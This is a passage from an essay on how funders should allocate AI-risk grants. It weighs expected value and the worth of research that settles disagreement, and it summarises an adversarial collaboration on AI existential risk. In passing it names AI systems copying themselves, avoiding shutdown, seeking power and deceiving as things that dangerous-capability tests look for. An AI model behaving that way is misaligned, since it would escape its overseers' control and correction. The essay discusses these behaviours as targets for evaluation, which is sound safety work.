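| Preventing seizures of power | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A small funder who wants to reduce expected risk as much as possible should give the whole grant to alignment, because splitting it would lower the expected benefit. Disagreement alone is therefore not a reason to spread a small grant across mechanisms.

A large funder has a better reason to spread its money, because the first grants in a field usually pay for its best projects. After enough grants to alignment, the next one would do more good elsewhere. Large funders can also learn which projects work and move money towards them later. Small donors can get much of the same benefit by each supporting the most neglected good project they know, since together they will cover many fields.

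The last option is to pay for research on the shares before choosing. If a study could establish which adviser was right, the funder would give the grant to alignment half the time and to preventing seizures of power the other half, for an average of 0.035 points instead of 0.025. If benefits are proportional to spending, the study would be worth up to 29% of the budget, because the remaining 71% would then achieve as much as the full budget would without the study. If the study had only a 5% chance of settling the question, it would be worth at most 2%. If both advisers recommended the same grant, the study would not improve the decision.

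### Would more research settle the disagreement?

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues concluded from the disagreement in their 2020 survey that studying the scenarios more closely would be very valuable. They acknowledged that researchers had already tried to clarify these issues and still disagreed, which could mean that progress is difficult. But they thought the field had made too little effort to tell, and that plenty of easy work remained.

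These two views are compatible, because the value of a study is the chance that it settles a question multiplied by the benefit of settling it. Wide disagreement suggests that many people are making the wrong choices, which increases the benefit. But if the disagreement persists after serious attempts to resolve it, that suggests another study has a low chance of settling the question.

A later experiment gives some evidence about that chance. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median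 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

The groups disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust arguments with many steps, and two months of discussion did little to change that. The disagreement was not just a misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

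Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. Other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

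This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the shares through debate. But the project was about total risk, and people might find it easier to agree on how a catastrophe would happen than on whether it will. The study was also small, and Rosenberg and colleagues think others might find better questions. Theory didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so experiments may persuade them more than further argument would.

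Waiting for the evidence also risks funding research too late. In the summit survey, 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the year when most of the cruxes would resolve. If they are right, a funder who waits until then to choose between mechanisms could miss much of the time when the money would have been useful.

The best research to fund first is therefore research that would reduce the risk even if the shares stayed unsettled. Tests for deception and other dangerous abilities are good candidates. Experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study rated them both important and tractable, and evaluations of dangerous abilities were among the few cruxes that mattered to both of Rosenberg's groups. A study that only asked more experts to divide 100% among the same mechanisms would be much less valuable, unless a funder could name in advance a grant that the answer would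 change.
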